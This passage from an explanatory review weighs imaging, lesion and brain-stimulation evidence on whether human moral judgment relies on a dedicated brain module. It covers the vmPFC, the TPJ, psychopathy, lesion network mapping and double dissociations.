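An earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies, *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition* (Sevinc and Spreng, 2014), also helps to explain the shared regions. It compared studies in which people made moral judgments with studies in which they merely saw or read moral material while doing something else, such as deciding whether a photograph was taken indoors. Both kinds of study activated parts of the default network, which people use when they remember their past, imagine events or think about other minds. The TPJ was more consistently active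 when people had to judge, and the left amygdala when they didn't. Anyone judging a written story must imagine the scene and the people in it, so we would expect parts of the default network to be active even if there were no moral module.

### From a region to a mental process

A researcher who concludes from vmPFC activity that someone is having an emotion is making a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process. Experiments directly support the opposite inference, that the vmPFC tends to be active when people have an emotion. Reverse inference is much weaker when a region is active in many other situations.

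Activity in a brain region can be weak evidence that someone is making a moral judgment, even if moral judgments usually activate that region. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of experiments on moral judgment and 30 per cent of all other experiments. If one experiment in ten is about moral judgment, then among 1,000 experiments the region will be active in 80 experiments on moral judgment and 270 others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an experiment was about moral judgment, given only that the region was active, is 80 out of 350, or 23 per cent. If half of all experiments were about moral judgment, the probability would be 73 per cent, so the strength of the inference depends partly on what else people might have been doing.

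The regions in the meta-analyses are active in many situations. Fu and colleagues searched a database of imaging experiments for activity in the places where dilemmas and simpler cases differed. They found 300 experiments for the left TPJ, 322 for the right TPJ and 248 for the dmPFC, while their own meta-analysis contained only 62 moral comparisons. They also found that several of the regions were active more often in studies that mention the word "moral" than in studies that don't. This makes a link with morality more likely, but a region for theory of mind would show the same pattern, because moral stories involve people with intentions.

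Greene's theory also relies on reverse inference when it treats vmPFC activity as a sign of emotion. The region responds to the value of food and money too, and in Shenhav and Greene's experiment it was most active when people combined considerations. Studies of patients with vmPFC damage test whether moral judgment needs the region, and they don't depend on this inference.

### The choice of control task

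Researchers identify moral activity in a brain scan by subtracting the activity recorded during a comparison task, so the result depends on the task they choose. If people consider a moral dilemma in one condition and stare at a cross in the other, the difference will include activity from reading, imagining, deciding and pressing a button. A more similar comparison task removes more of this activity, but usually leaves some that is unrelated to morality.

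| Moral task | Control task | Other differences between them |
|---|---|---|
| Judge "We break the law when necessary" | Judge "Stones are made of water" | people, motives, possible punishment |
| Judge "A steals a car" | Check the grammar of "A waits a walk" | ownership, intention, a sentence that makes sense |
| Read "He shot the victim to death" | Read "He licked the dirty toilet" | a second person, a death |
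| Decide whether to push a man off a bridge | Decide between a bus and a train | fear, vivid violence, the number of lives at stake |
| Judge a moral conflict | Judge a social conflict | perhaps guilt, or how much is at stake |

This may be why some published findings directly contradict each other. Some researchers found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and TPJ for moral judgments than for judgments of fact or grammar, while others found less.

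Researchers' ideas of what is moral also vary. Sevinc and Spreng found no accepted criterion, so they included a study if its researchers described the material as moral. Fu and colleagues' sample includes comparisons of helping with harming, and of personal with impersonal dilemmas. Both sides of these comparisons have moral content, so they can't isolate brain activity specific to moral judgment.

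*Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (Ambrase, Müller and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of moral, risky and ambiguous decisions that takes the control task into account. When the control required no decision, activation was consistent across studies in regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex and the right orbitofrontal cortex. When the control was another decision, activation was also consistent in the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, and those results came mostly from moral experiments. The left angular gyrus peak is about six millimetres from one that Fu and colleagues label left TPJ, so the two groups are probably describing the same finding under different names.

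The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the control task, though, because the two groups of experiments also differed in subject matter. Only 7 of the 35 experiments with a simple control were about morality, compared with 41 of the 63 that used a decision as the control. Ambrase and colleagues had too few moral experiments with simple controls to separate the two effects.

Another solution is to keep the test sentence the same and change the one before it. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people read a sentence in which a driver speeds up. In one version, the preceding sentence said that children were crossing the road. In another, it said that the car had no petrol, so speeding up made no sense. In a third, it was an ordinary remark. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp using electroencephalography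 (EEG), which measures the timing of brain responses much more precisely than fMRI but is poor at locating them.

In the 33 readers analysed, moral violations produced a long-lasting positive voltage towards the back of the head, starting about 300 milliseconds after the crucial word. The response to nonsense began later and seemed to be further forward. The size of the late positive response to moral violations varied with people's ratings of how acceptable each act was, even after controlling for plausibility, but it did not vary with plausibility after controlling for acceptability. The response was fast, and apparently automatic, since people were reading only to understand the text. Both features are on Fodor's list of the marks of a module.

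It may still be a response to emotion. Meng and colleagues deliberately chose moral items that people found more moving than the other versions, and a car accelerating towards children would alarm almost anyone. A better comparison would add equally frightening events that are nobody's fault, such as a driver's brakes failing as the children step into the road.

### Separate regions for separate kinds of wrong

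If there are several moral modules, researchers may have been wrong to look for a region common to every moral judgment. Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues looked for such a region in 2011 using stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust. Each kind of wrong activated a different network of regions, and activity differed more between kinds than between acts of the same kind that participants judged wrong and acts they judged acceptable. Only the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more active for all three kinds than for neutral stories. But it also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants did not think were wrong, so its activity did not depend on whether they judged an act wrong.

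In *Modular morals*, Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues (2024) tested whether the seven kinds of cooperation in Curry's theory have separate bases in the brain. In a meta-analysis of earlier imaging studies, they found evidence for a mixture of specific and general mechanisms. They also compared brain scans of 607 people with their answers to a questionnaire about how relevant each kind of cooperation was to their moral judgments. If each kind depended on its own region, people who cared more about loyalty, for example, might have more grey matter in the region for loyalty. No such association remained significant after they corrected for the number of locations tested.

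The sample was large for this field, so the result is fairly good evidence that moral values don't have strong, simple links with the size of particular brain regions. It is only weak evidence against modules, because someone who cares a lot about fairness needn't have a bigger fairness module, just as someone who loves painting needn't have a bigger visual cortex. A module that everyone shares might also vary little between people. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude only that the mechanisms of morality either aren't localised or can't be located from grey-matter volume.

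Frederic Hopp and colleagues (2023) looked instead at patterns of brain activity in 64 people as they judged stories about violations of different moral foundations. A conventional analysis compares a region's average activity between conditions. Pattern decoding tests whether a program can tell the conditions apart using the activity of many voxels together. Suppose one voxel responds strongly to cruelty and weakly to impurity, while its neighbour does the reverse. Their average is the same for both, so a conventional analysis finds no difference, but a program that uses each voxel's activity separately can tell cruelty from impurity. Researchers test the program on scans that weren't used to train it, to check that it hasn't merely memorised the data.

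Hopp and colleagues found that, across the moral foundations, judging violations activated regions associated with theory of mind more than judging breaches of mere convention did. But each foundation also had a distinguishable pattern of activity, spread widely over the cortex. These patterns varied with people's political views, which would fit the claim of moral foundations theory that culture and experience edit an innate first draft.

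This result doesn't establish that moral foundations are modules, although it is the imaging result their supporters would most hope for. A program can use any consistent difference between the stories to tell them apart. A story about a beating may make people imagine pain and movement, while one about eating something disgusting may make them imagine a taste. A program could probably also distinguish stories about kitchens from stories about gardens, but nobody would infer that people have a kitchen module. Researchers would have to show that the brain patterns depend on what makes an act wrong, even when stories about different foundations contain the same kinds of people, places and bodily sensations.

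### A brain pattern that predicts wrongness

People judge some wrong acts to be worse than others. For example, they think stealing a wheelchair is more serious than stealing a pen. In the preprint *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, Hopp and colleagues looked for a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong a person will judge an act to be. Methods of this kind usually give each voxel a positive or negative weight, multiply it by the voxel's activity and add up the results. With a good set of weights, the total is higher the more wrong someone thinks the act is.

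The researchers developed the pattern with data from 64 people and checked it in three further groups of 30, 27 and 30. The 151 participants came from more than one culture. Checking the pattern in new people matters because software can always find weights that fit the original group, if only by chance. The successful pattern spanned many brain regions, including some beneath the cortex. Although the researchers also looked for systems specific to care, fairness or purity, they conclude that the brain has a shared code for wrongness.

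The pattern is evidence against strong localisation, since no single region accounted for the prediction. It also gives some support to unity, because one set of weights worked for many kinds of wrong. But this kind of unity doesn't require a single mechanism. Several mechanisms could each respond to a different kind of wrong, and a weighted sum of them all would still rise with wrongness.

The preprint's title calls the signature "specific", which is easy to confuse with "domain-specific". A medical test is specific if it rarely comes back positive in people who don't have the disease. Similarly, a brain signature of wrongness is specific if it responds to wrongness but not much to other things, such as unpleasant pictures. A signature can be specific in this sense without depending on anything that works only on moral matters, just as a fitness tracker can distinguish cycling from swimming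 by combining heart rate with movement, even though no organ is used only for cycling.

Even in the medical sense, the signature's specificity depends on which alternatives researchers have tested. Hopp and colleagues compared it with negative feelings and disgust, and found that the brain's representations of these only partly overlap with its representation of wrongness, so the signature is unlikely to be just a measure of how bad people feel. To rule out other explanations, they would need to know how it responds to other graded judgments about people, such as how foolish, rude or dangerous their acts are.

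### Moral and perceptual choices on the same pictures

Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) made the most carefully matched comparison of moral and perceptual judgments so far, in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*. They showed 53 students in Zurich pairs of pictures, including scenes of robbery, domestic abuse, drinking and sport. In some blocks of trials, the students chose the picture that showed the more severe moral violation, and in others the picture that covered more of its grey background. Both tasks used the same set of pictures and the same buttons, so a difference in brain activity between the tasks could not be due to the pictures or the button presses.

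Before the scan, each student rated all 73 pictures for moral severity and for size, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers had edited the pictures and run seven pilot experiments to make sure that the two ratings were unrelated. They used each student's own ratings to make easy and difficult pairs, and defined conflict as 100 minus the difference between the two pictures' ratings. A pair rated 80 and 52 for severity has a moral conflict of 72, and a pair rated 80 and 76 has a conflict of 96. A moral choice counted as correct if the student picked the picture they had earlier rated as worse. Moral conflict affected the speed and accuracy of the moral choices but not of the size choices, and size conflict affected only the size choices.

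The researchers fitted both kinds of choice with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold on one side, and then responds. The average speed at which evidence builds up, called the drift rate, is

δ = kE

where E is the difference between the two pictures and k measures how efficiently the person uses it. If α is the distance between the two thresholds, and the noise has a standard size, then the probability of a correct choice is

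P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−αδ))

Suppose α is 2 and k is 0.05 per percentage point. A difference of 28 points gives a drift rate of 1.4, and the person chooses correctly 94 per cent of the time after gathering evidence for about 0.6 seconds on average. A difference of 4 points gives a drift rate of 0.2, and accuracy falls to 60 per cent even though the person takes longer, about 1 second on average. A more cautious person would have a larger α and be slower but more accurate.

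This version of the model accounted for both moral and perceptual choices better than the other three that Zhu and colleagues tried. People who were more efficient in one task tended to be more efficient in the other (a correlation of 0.45), and the same was true of caution (0.54). The two tasks therefore looked alike at the middle of Marr's three levels, which concerns procedure.

No brain region responded significantly to both moral conflict and conflict over size. As moral conflict rose, activity increased in the rear part of the right TPJ, the dlPFC and the dmPFC. As conflict over size rose, activity increased in visual areas at the back of the brain and decreased in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. The researchers conclude that the brain uses a similar decision procedure for the two tasks but implements it differently, and that moral conflict has its own neural basis.

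The similarity of procedure is less informative than it sounds, because drift-diffusion models fit a wide range of quick choices between two options, so this one was likely to fit too. The model also starts from the severity ratings and describes how people choose between them. It doesn't explain how anyone gets from a picture of a man holding a gun to a rating of 80, which is the most interesting part of the moral task. Mikhail's theory of rules and Prinz's theory of sentiments are both about that earlier step. The researchers acknowledge that they studied how people resolve conflict and not how they work out moral value.

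The evidence for different implementation is stronger, but uneven. In a direct comparison, the rear right TPJ and the dlPFC responded more to moral conflict than to conflict over size. The dmPFC responded significantly to only one kind of conflict, but the difference between its two responses could have been due to chance. The study found no shared regions, but it could have missed some, because a region involved in both tasks may fall just short of the threshold in one. Zhu and colleagues also recommend pattern analysis to look for shared mechanisms that their method may not have detected.

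The two tasks did overlap considerably in the activity linked to response time. In both, slower responses went with more activity in much the same regions, including parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. The researchers treat response time as a sign of general processes such as attention and effort, and separate it statistically from conflict. This is a sensible way to find what differs between the tasks, but it may attribute some of the activity from shared decision processes to response time. The experiment suggests that people use a general system to reach and carry out a choice, but get the information for it from different places depending on the task.

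The vmPFC and the striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, did not respond reliably to moral conflict or to the value of the chosen picture. These are the main regions in theories that explain moral choice by general valuation. Many earlier experiments asked people to weigh a moral consideration against money, as Crockett's did with electric shocks. Such a trade may need a common scale of value, while deciding which of two crimes is worse may not. If so, valuation regions may be important for choosing what to do but not needed for every judgment of wrongness.

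### Moral or merely social?

Zhu and colleagues present their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in groups led humans to evolve neural mechanisms for dealing with other people. But a mechanism for dealing with people isn't necessarily a moral one. A student deciding which of two assaults is worse has to work out what the attacker intends and how much the victim is suffering, but she can ignore the people when deciding which picture is larger. The two tasks therefore differ in social content and probably emotion, as well as in moral content.

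The location of the activity makes a social explanation plausible. Other researchers have associated the rear part of the TPJ with theory of mind and the front part with attention, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that difficult moral choices require more perspective-taking. If they are right, the region responds to moral conflict because difficult cases make people think harder about what the people in the pictures are doing. It might then respond just as much to a difficult social question that isn't moral, such as who is in love with whom.

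Two studies that both report "TPJ activity" may not be reporting activity in the same tissue. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the spot that responded to moral conflict is about 23 millimetres from the one that responded to conflict over size. The right TPJ peaks in Fu and colleagues' meta-analysis are 19 to 24 millimetres from the moral-conflict spot and about 15 millimetres from the size-conflict spot. Peaks are imprecise, however, and when Zhu and colleagues examined TPJ areas taken from an earlier meta-analysis of morality, these did respond more positively to moral conflict.

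Comparisons of moral and social judgments don't settle whether any brain region handles only moral questions. One experiment in Fu and colleagues' sample compared moral conflicts with social ones in 16 people and reported six peaks of greater activity for the moral conflicts. Hopp and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of convention, which also involve people and rules, and found more activity for the moral violations in regions for theory of mind. The simplest explanation is that people think more about an offender's intentions when the offence is serious, which doesn't require a region dedicated to morality.

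Zhu and colleagues chose not to use a social control task because they worried that asking about the gender or race of the people in the pictures might influence moral judgment and make the comparison less clear. Other social questions might avoid this problem. Students could choose which of the same pictures shows people who seem to know each other better, or which shows someone more surprised. Researchers would again have to make easy and difficult pairs from each student's own ratings, and check that those ratings were unrelated to moral severity. If activity in the rear right TPJ rose as much with the difficulty of these choices as it did with the difficulty of the moral choices, its response to moral conflict would look like ordinary theory of mind. If it rose only for the moral choices, Zhu and colleagues would have much better evidence that some of the activity is specifically moral.

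## What do brain damage and brain stimulation show?

Brain scans can show that a region is active when people make moral judgments, but not whether it helps produce them. To test whether moral judgment depends on a region, researchers study people whose judgments changed after a brain injury, or briefly interfere with the region in healthy people.

Moral judgment may depend on a brain region that is not a moral module. Someone who can no longer understand sentences will fail a test made of trolley problems, but that wouldn't make the language areas a moral faculty. Which other abilities the person loses or keeps matters as much as whether their moral judgment is impaired.

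In *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013), Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues trace the idea of a moral centre in the brain to the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who suggested in 1874 that there was a centre for moral feelings and that some people were born without such feelings. They also describe the case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who in 1848 survived an explosion that drove a metal bar through the front of his brain. Gage recovered his speech and movement, but he changed from a careful, efficient man into a rude, impatient one who couldn't stick to a plan. His case concerns conduct rather than judgment, and sticking to a plan isn't a specifically moral ability. Even so, Marazziti and colleagues conclude from later work that the vmPFC may be the main centre of an innate moral sense.

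### Adults with damage to the vmPFC

In the strong version of universal moral grammar, emotion follows moral judgement, so people with damaged emotional circuits should make normal moral judgements. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested this in six adults with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, four from burst aneurysms and two from tumour surgery. The patients' general intelligence was largely intact, but most of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Disturbing pictures also did not produce the normal change in their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

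The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to brain areas less important for emotion. Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen were non-moral, 11 were impersonal moral dilemmas like Denise's, and 21 were personal ones like Frank's.

The patients answered differently from the comparison groups on only 13 of the personal dilemmas, the ones on which people within those groups disagreed. One asked whether they would smother their own baby to save several people. On all 13, a larger share of patients said yes than in either comparison group. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people, so if 30 per cent of healthy people said they would smother the baby, we would expect about 67 per cent of patients to say so.

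On the other eight personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient said no, like almost everyone else. The groups did not differ significantly on the impersonal or non-moral questions either, though a study of only six patients could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Healthy raters found the eight easy dilemmas just as emotional as the 13 hard ones, so a lack of emotion can't fully explain the patients' answers. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives. Only the rule against harm applies to abandoning the baby. In the smothering case the two rules conflict, and most people's horror at the act helps them decide, but the patients felt less of it.

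This is evidence against the strong version of moral grammar, at least for hard cases. It's also awkward for Prinz, who thinks moral judgments consist partly of emotions, because people with severely blunted guilt and empathy still condemned selfish harm. Prinz could reply that these people still had some emotions. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage turn down unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. So they don't consistently prefer whatever produces the best total result, as a utilitarian would.

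An independent group found much the same thing. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept personal violations, and quicker to do so, but they answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas as the healthy people did. *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues, 2010) then measured skin conductance during the task. Healthy people showed a skin conductance response before endorsing a personal violation, and those with stronger responses endorsed fewer violations. The patients showed no such response. This links their unusual answers to missing emotion more directly than a general report that a patient lacks empathy.

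People answering a question that begins "Would you" are predicting their own behaviour, which is not quite the same as judging an act. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by asking about other people in more ordinary situations. Their stories varied in whether a character meant to do harm and whether the character did harm. Nine vmPFC patients, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

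The patients rated successful harms, accidents and harmless acts normally, but they were much more lenient than the others about failed attempts. All nine thought it more permissible to try and fail to poison someone than to poison someone by accident. They still gave some weight to intention, because they rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts. Young and colleagues propose that these patients can identify a harmful intention but don't react to it emotionally, because nothing bad has happened.

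Under that explanation, the problem extends beyond morality. People with vmPFC damage react fairly normally, and sometimes too strongly, to an actual loss of money, but they react weakly to emotional events that they must infer, such as a murder that didn't happen. The vmPFC therefore seems to be necessary for some moral judgments because of a function it also serves in non-moral matters. This doesn't fit well with Marazziti and colleagues' idea of a moral centre.

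### Damage in childhood

People whose vmPFC is damaged in adulthood have already had years of moral education. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved badly, as people injured in adulthood do. Unlike those people, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, as if they had never learned the rules.

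In a later study, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that patients whose vmPFC was damaged before the age of 18 were more willing than other people to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. The adult patients of Koenigs and colleagues, by contrast, unanimously rejected selfish harms like abandoning the baby. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, the 2014 findings suggest that people need the region to acquire moral competence, which includes learning to consider others' welfare as well as their own interests.

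The difference suggests that the vmPFC matters more for acquiring moral rules than for remembering them. Anderson's two patients also failed to learn from punishment and largely ignored the future consequences of their choices, including in a gambling task. A child who doesn't learn from punishment will fail to learn many things, including moral rules. Cushman's and Crockett's value-learning theories predict this combination of moral and wider deficits. A nativist could still say that early damage stops an innate moral faculty from maturing, but the evidence from early damage supports the value-learning theories somewhat more than it supports a moral module.

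### Disrupting the right TPJ

Brain injuries are rarely confined to one region, and researchers can seldom test the same person before and after an injury. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) partly avoids both problems. A coil held against the head produces a magnetic field, which induces weak currents in the brain tissue beneath it and temporarily stops the cells there from firing normally.

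Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, used this method on the region researchers most often link to theory of mind. In one experiment, volunteers received stimulation for 25 minutes and then judged a series of stories. In the other, they received a half-second burst at the moment of judgment. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed.

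People judged such failed attempts more leniently when their right TPJ was disrupted. Their answers moved by an average of about one step on the seven-point scale, according to Discover's *Magnets Can Change Your Moral Values*. MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* reports that stimulating a nearby site made almost no difference. It quotes Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, as saying that the effect biased people's judgments without completely reversing them. The samples were very small, with eight people in one experiment and 12 in the other, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*.

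During the stimulation, people gave less weight to what the man knew and more to what happened to his girlfriend. They didn't have trouble deciding whether anything was wrong, as they should have if the stimulation had disabled a moral faculty. The right TPJ also responds to morally unimportant beliefs, so the simplest explanation is that the stimulation interfered with a general ability to think about minds. Hauser and colleagues could accept this, because on their view the moral faculty gets its information about an agent's intentions from general systems. The experiment is evidence about one of the faculty's supposed sources of information, but it doesn't show whether the faculty exists.

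Later experiments gave less consistent results. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of failed attempts and sometimes mainly judgments of accidents. They suspect that the region has more than one function and that different methods reveal different ones.

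In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) passed a weak current between the left and right TPJ. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current in one direction reduced blame for failed attempts, while current in the other increased blame for successful harms. Because this method alters both sides at once, it can't show which side caused these effects.

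The right TPJ may also do something besides reading intentions. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment*, disrupted it while people considered dilemmas. The same review reports that participants then made fewer utilitarian choices in the impersonal dilemmas. A failure to read minds doesn't obviously explain this, because nobody's beliefs are in doubt when Denise throws the switch. (Disrupting the right dlPFC reduced utilitarian choices in the personal dilemmas, as Greene's dual-process theory would predict.) Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, argue instead that the right TPJ signals conflicts between moral values and money, using a task in which people could give to a good cause at a cost to themselves.

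A larger experiment, *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation*, supports a role for the right TPJ in detecting bad intentions. Sixty-six adults watched clips of deliberate harm, accidental harm and neutral actions while doing an unrelated attention task. Single pulses to the right TPJ selectively strengthened an early electrical brain response, which the study connects with malicious intentions. But the participants weren't making explicit moral judgments, so this is evidence more about how quickly people register intentions than about how they decide whether an act is wrong.

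### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are often described as understanding everything about other people except why it's wrong to hurt them. If that were accurate, they would be the best evidence for a moral module. The psychologist James Blair tested the idea in 1995 by giving Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. Unlike the other patients, the psychopaths did not separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining their answers.

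Blair had proposed that people have a mechanism that makes them stop when they see someone in distress, and that children learn to treat hitting as a special kind of wrong because it triggers this mechanism. Someone who lacked it should treat hitting as wrong only because of a rule, like chewing gum in class. The psychopaths did the opposite, saying that even breaches of convention would be wrong if there were no rule against them. Blair suggested that they were trying to show the staff that they had reformed. That is plausible, but it would make the men's answers a poor guide to what they understood.

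In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues changed the test so that participants would gain nothing by calling every act a moral wrong. They told participants how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule, and asked them to sort the acts accordingly. Among 109 prisoners, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Blair's finding, from ten men, is therefore no longer good evidence that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ, so the result does not prove that every psychopath understands the distinction perfectly.

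A psychopath who sorts the acts correctly might only be reporting what other people think, as an atheist can say which acts a church regards as sins. Aharoni asked about other people's views, so the test can't rule this out. Psychopaths also learn poorly from punishment and have problems with attention, as May emphasises, so even a clear moral deficit in this group would not show that a separate moral mechanism had failed.

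### Different injuries, one network

Injuries to different parts of the brain sometimes lead to similar changes in behaviour. One possible reason is that the injured parts belong to the same network, so damage to any of them disrupts it. Lesion network mapping is a method for finding such networks.

Researchers first trace each injury (or lesion) from a published scan onto a standard map of the brain. Since they rarely have scans from before the injury, they use fMRI recordings from a large group of healthy people at rest, often 1,000. In each healthy brain, they average the signal across the area matching the patient's injury and calculate its correlation with the signal in every other voxel. Averaging the results over all the healthy people gives a map of the regions to which the injured tissue is normally connected. "Connected" here means only that activity in two places tends to vary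 together, which doesn't require a direct nerve pathway between them. The researchers then overlay the patients' maps and look for regions that appear in most of them.

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to 17 people who had begun to commit crimes after a brain lesion. Some lesions were in the prefrontal cortex and others in the temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in every case. But all 17 lesion sites were connected to the same network, which differed from the networks for several other disorders. The researchers found a similar pattern in 23 further cases where it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes. Earlier imaging studies had linked parts of the network to moral decisions, valuation and theory of mind.

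Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, reanalysed the same 17 lesions to find which regions work abnormally together during tasks. They replaced the resting scans of healthy people with results from 143 imaging studies of people with antisocial behaviour, and compared the lesions with 655 lesions from stroke patients. This time the maps agreed much less. Even the most consistent regions, such as the amygdala, appeared in only 5 of the 17 maps, despite a lenient statistical threshold. The overlap resembled brain activity associated with emotion and faces, and the lesions fell into four groups. Dugré and Potvin also report that the antisocial behaviour followed the lesion by an average of nine years, which is long enough for other causes to have contributed.

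The biggest of these studies is about aggression. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, found 61 cases in the medical literature, 29 of which were also in the earlier research on crime. No region was damaged in even half of them. About 70 per cent of the lesions were connected to the vmPFC and some other regions, but this was less consistent than in several earlier studies using the method, so the researchers looked for subgroups. They found two:

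| | Anterior cingulate group | vmPFC group |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 14 | 47 |
| Typical connections | anterior cingulate cortex, insula, dlPFC, thalamus | vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, hippocampus, amygdala |
| Share of lesions with these connections | 90% | 80% |
| What the researchers think goes wrong | motivation | self-control |

The main objection to the method is that it may not be specific enough. Activity in some regions rises and falls with activity in much of the brain. If a region were connected to 70 per cent of all the places where lesions occur, we would expect it to appear in about 12 of any 17 maps, whatever the patients' symptoms. Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues have argued that the method tends to give similar maps for very different conditions because it repeatedly averages data from the same healthy brains.

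Researchers who use the method try to address this by comparing their patients with people whose lesions caused other symptoms. Miller and colleagues used 716 such lesions from 22 syndromes, and the main connections of both groups still stood out. This reasonably answers the simplest form of the objection, though they acknowledge that their precautions don't eliminate the risk of false positives. The comparison also can't correct for which patients get into the literature, because doctors write up the patient who becomes violent after a stroke but not the many with similar strokes who don't.

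Even an accurate map of this kind would describe moral performance rather than moral competence. A man who hits a nurse after a brain injury may know that he shouldn't, and be sorry afterwards. None of these three studies tested what the patients judged to be right or wrong. The problems with motivation and self-control that Miller and colleagues identify would also affect how someone eats, spends or drives.

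### What a double dissociation can show

Suppose a patient fails a test of moral judgment but passes a test of grammar. She may have lost a moral module, or the moral test may simply be harder. If the moral test requires 80 per cent of a healthy person's general mental capacity and the grammar test requires 40 per cent, an injury that leaves her with 60 per cent will produce this result. A second patient who failed the grammar test and passed the moral one would rule out that explanation, because a general loss could not impair the easier task and leave the harder one intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern across two patients a double dissociation, and they value it highly for this reason.

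Damage to the hippocampus, which helps people to remember and imagine scenes, moves people's moral judgements in the opposite direction from damage to the vmPFC. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than other people did. They were also more emotionally aroused during the task, as measured by skin conductance. These opposite effects aren't a double dissociation, because there is only one task and both groups can still do it. The results suggest that the two regions affect moral decisions in different ways, probably through emotion and imagination, which people also use for much else.

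Even a real double dissociation might not reveal two modules. The psychologist David Plaut showed this in 1995 with an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network first computed an approximate meaning from a word's letters. A set of "clean-up" units then shifted this towards the nearest meaning the network had learned, and the network converted that meaning into sounds. Plaut represented concrete words such as "desk" with more features of meaning than abstract words such as "fact", so the network came to rely more on clean-up for concrete words.

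When Plaut damaged the connections between letters and meaning, the network made more mistakes on abstract words than on concrete ones, because the clean-up connections could still correct many of the errors on concrete words. When he severely damaged the clean-up connections, it made more mistakes on concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for every word, so it had no separate module for either kind. But a neuropsychologist who saw two patients with these opposite patterns might conclude that the brain has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

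Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same part of the network could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. If researchers publish only their most striking cases, some double dissociations will be due to chance.

A defender of modules can fairly point out that Plaut's network did have parts with different jobs, and that his two kinds of damage correctly revealed them. But those jobs were guessing and cleaning up, not handling different kinds of word. The same could be true of morality. If one patient lost the ability to judge cruelty and another the ability to judge disloyalty, the reason might be that judging cruelty relies more on imagining pain and judging disloyalty more on remembering who belongs to which group.

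### The loss that would support a moral module

The most persuasive evidence for a single moral faculty would be a patient who could no longer tell right from wrong on any topic, but who still understood people's intentions, felt ordinary emotions, weighed pros and cons, and knew social conventions. Ideally, several patients with similar injuries would show this pattern, and others would show the reverse. Narrower losses would support other theories of moral modules.

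| Proposed mechanism | Loss that would support it | Closest finding so far | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moral faculty | Moral judgment fails on every topic while general abilities survive | Adult vmPFC damage | Most moral judgments survive, and emotional problems extend beyond morality |
| A module for each moral foundation | One patient no longer condemns impurity but still condemns cruelty, and another does the reverse | None in these studies | They mostly tested judgments about harm |
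| A moral domain separate from convention | A patient knows the rules but thinks authorities could permit cruelty | Blair's psychopaths | They made the opposite mistake, and a later test found no overall deficit |
| A mechanism for norms | A patient no longer cares about norms of any kind but keeps other motives | Gage | He also lost the ability to stick to his own plans |

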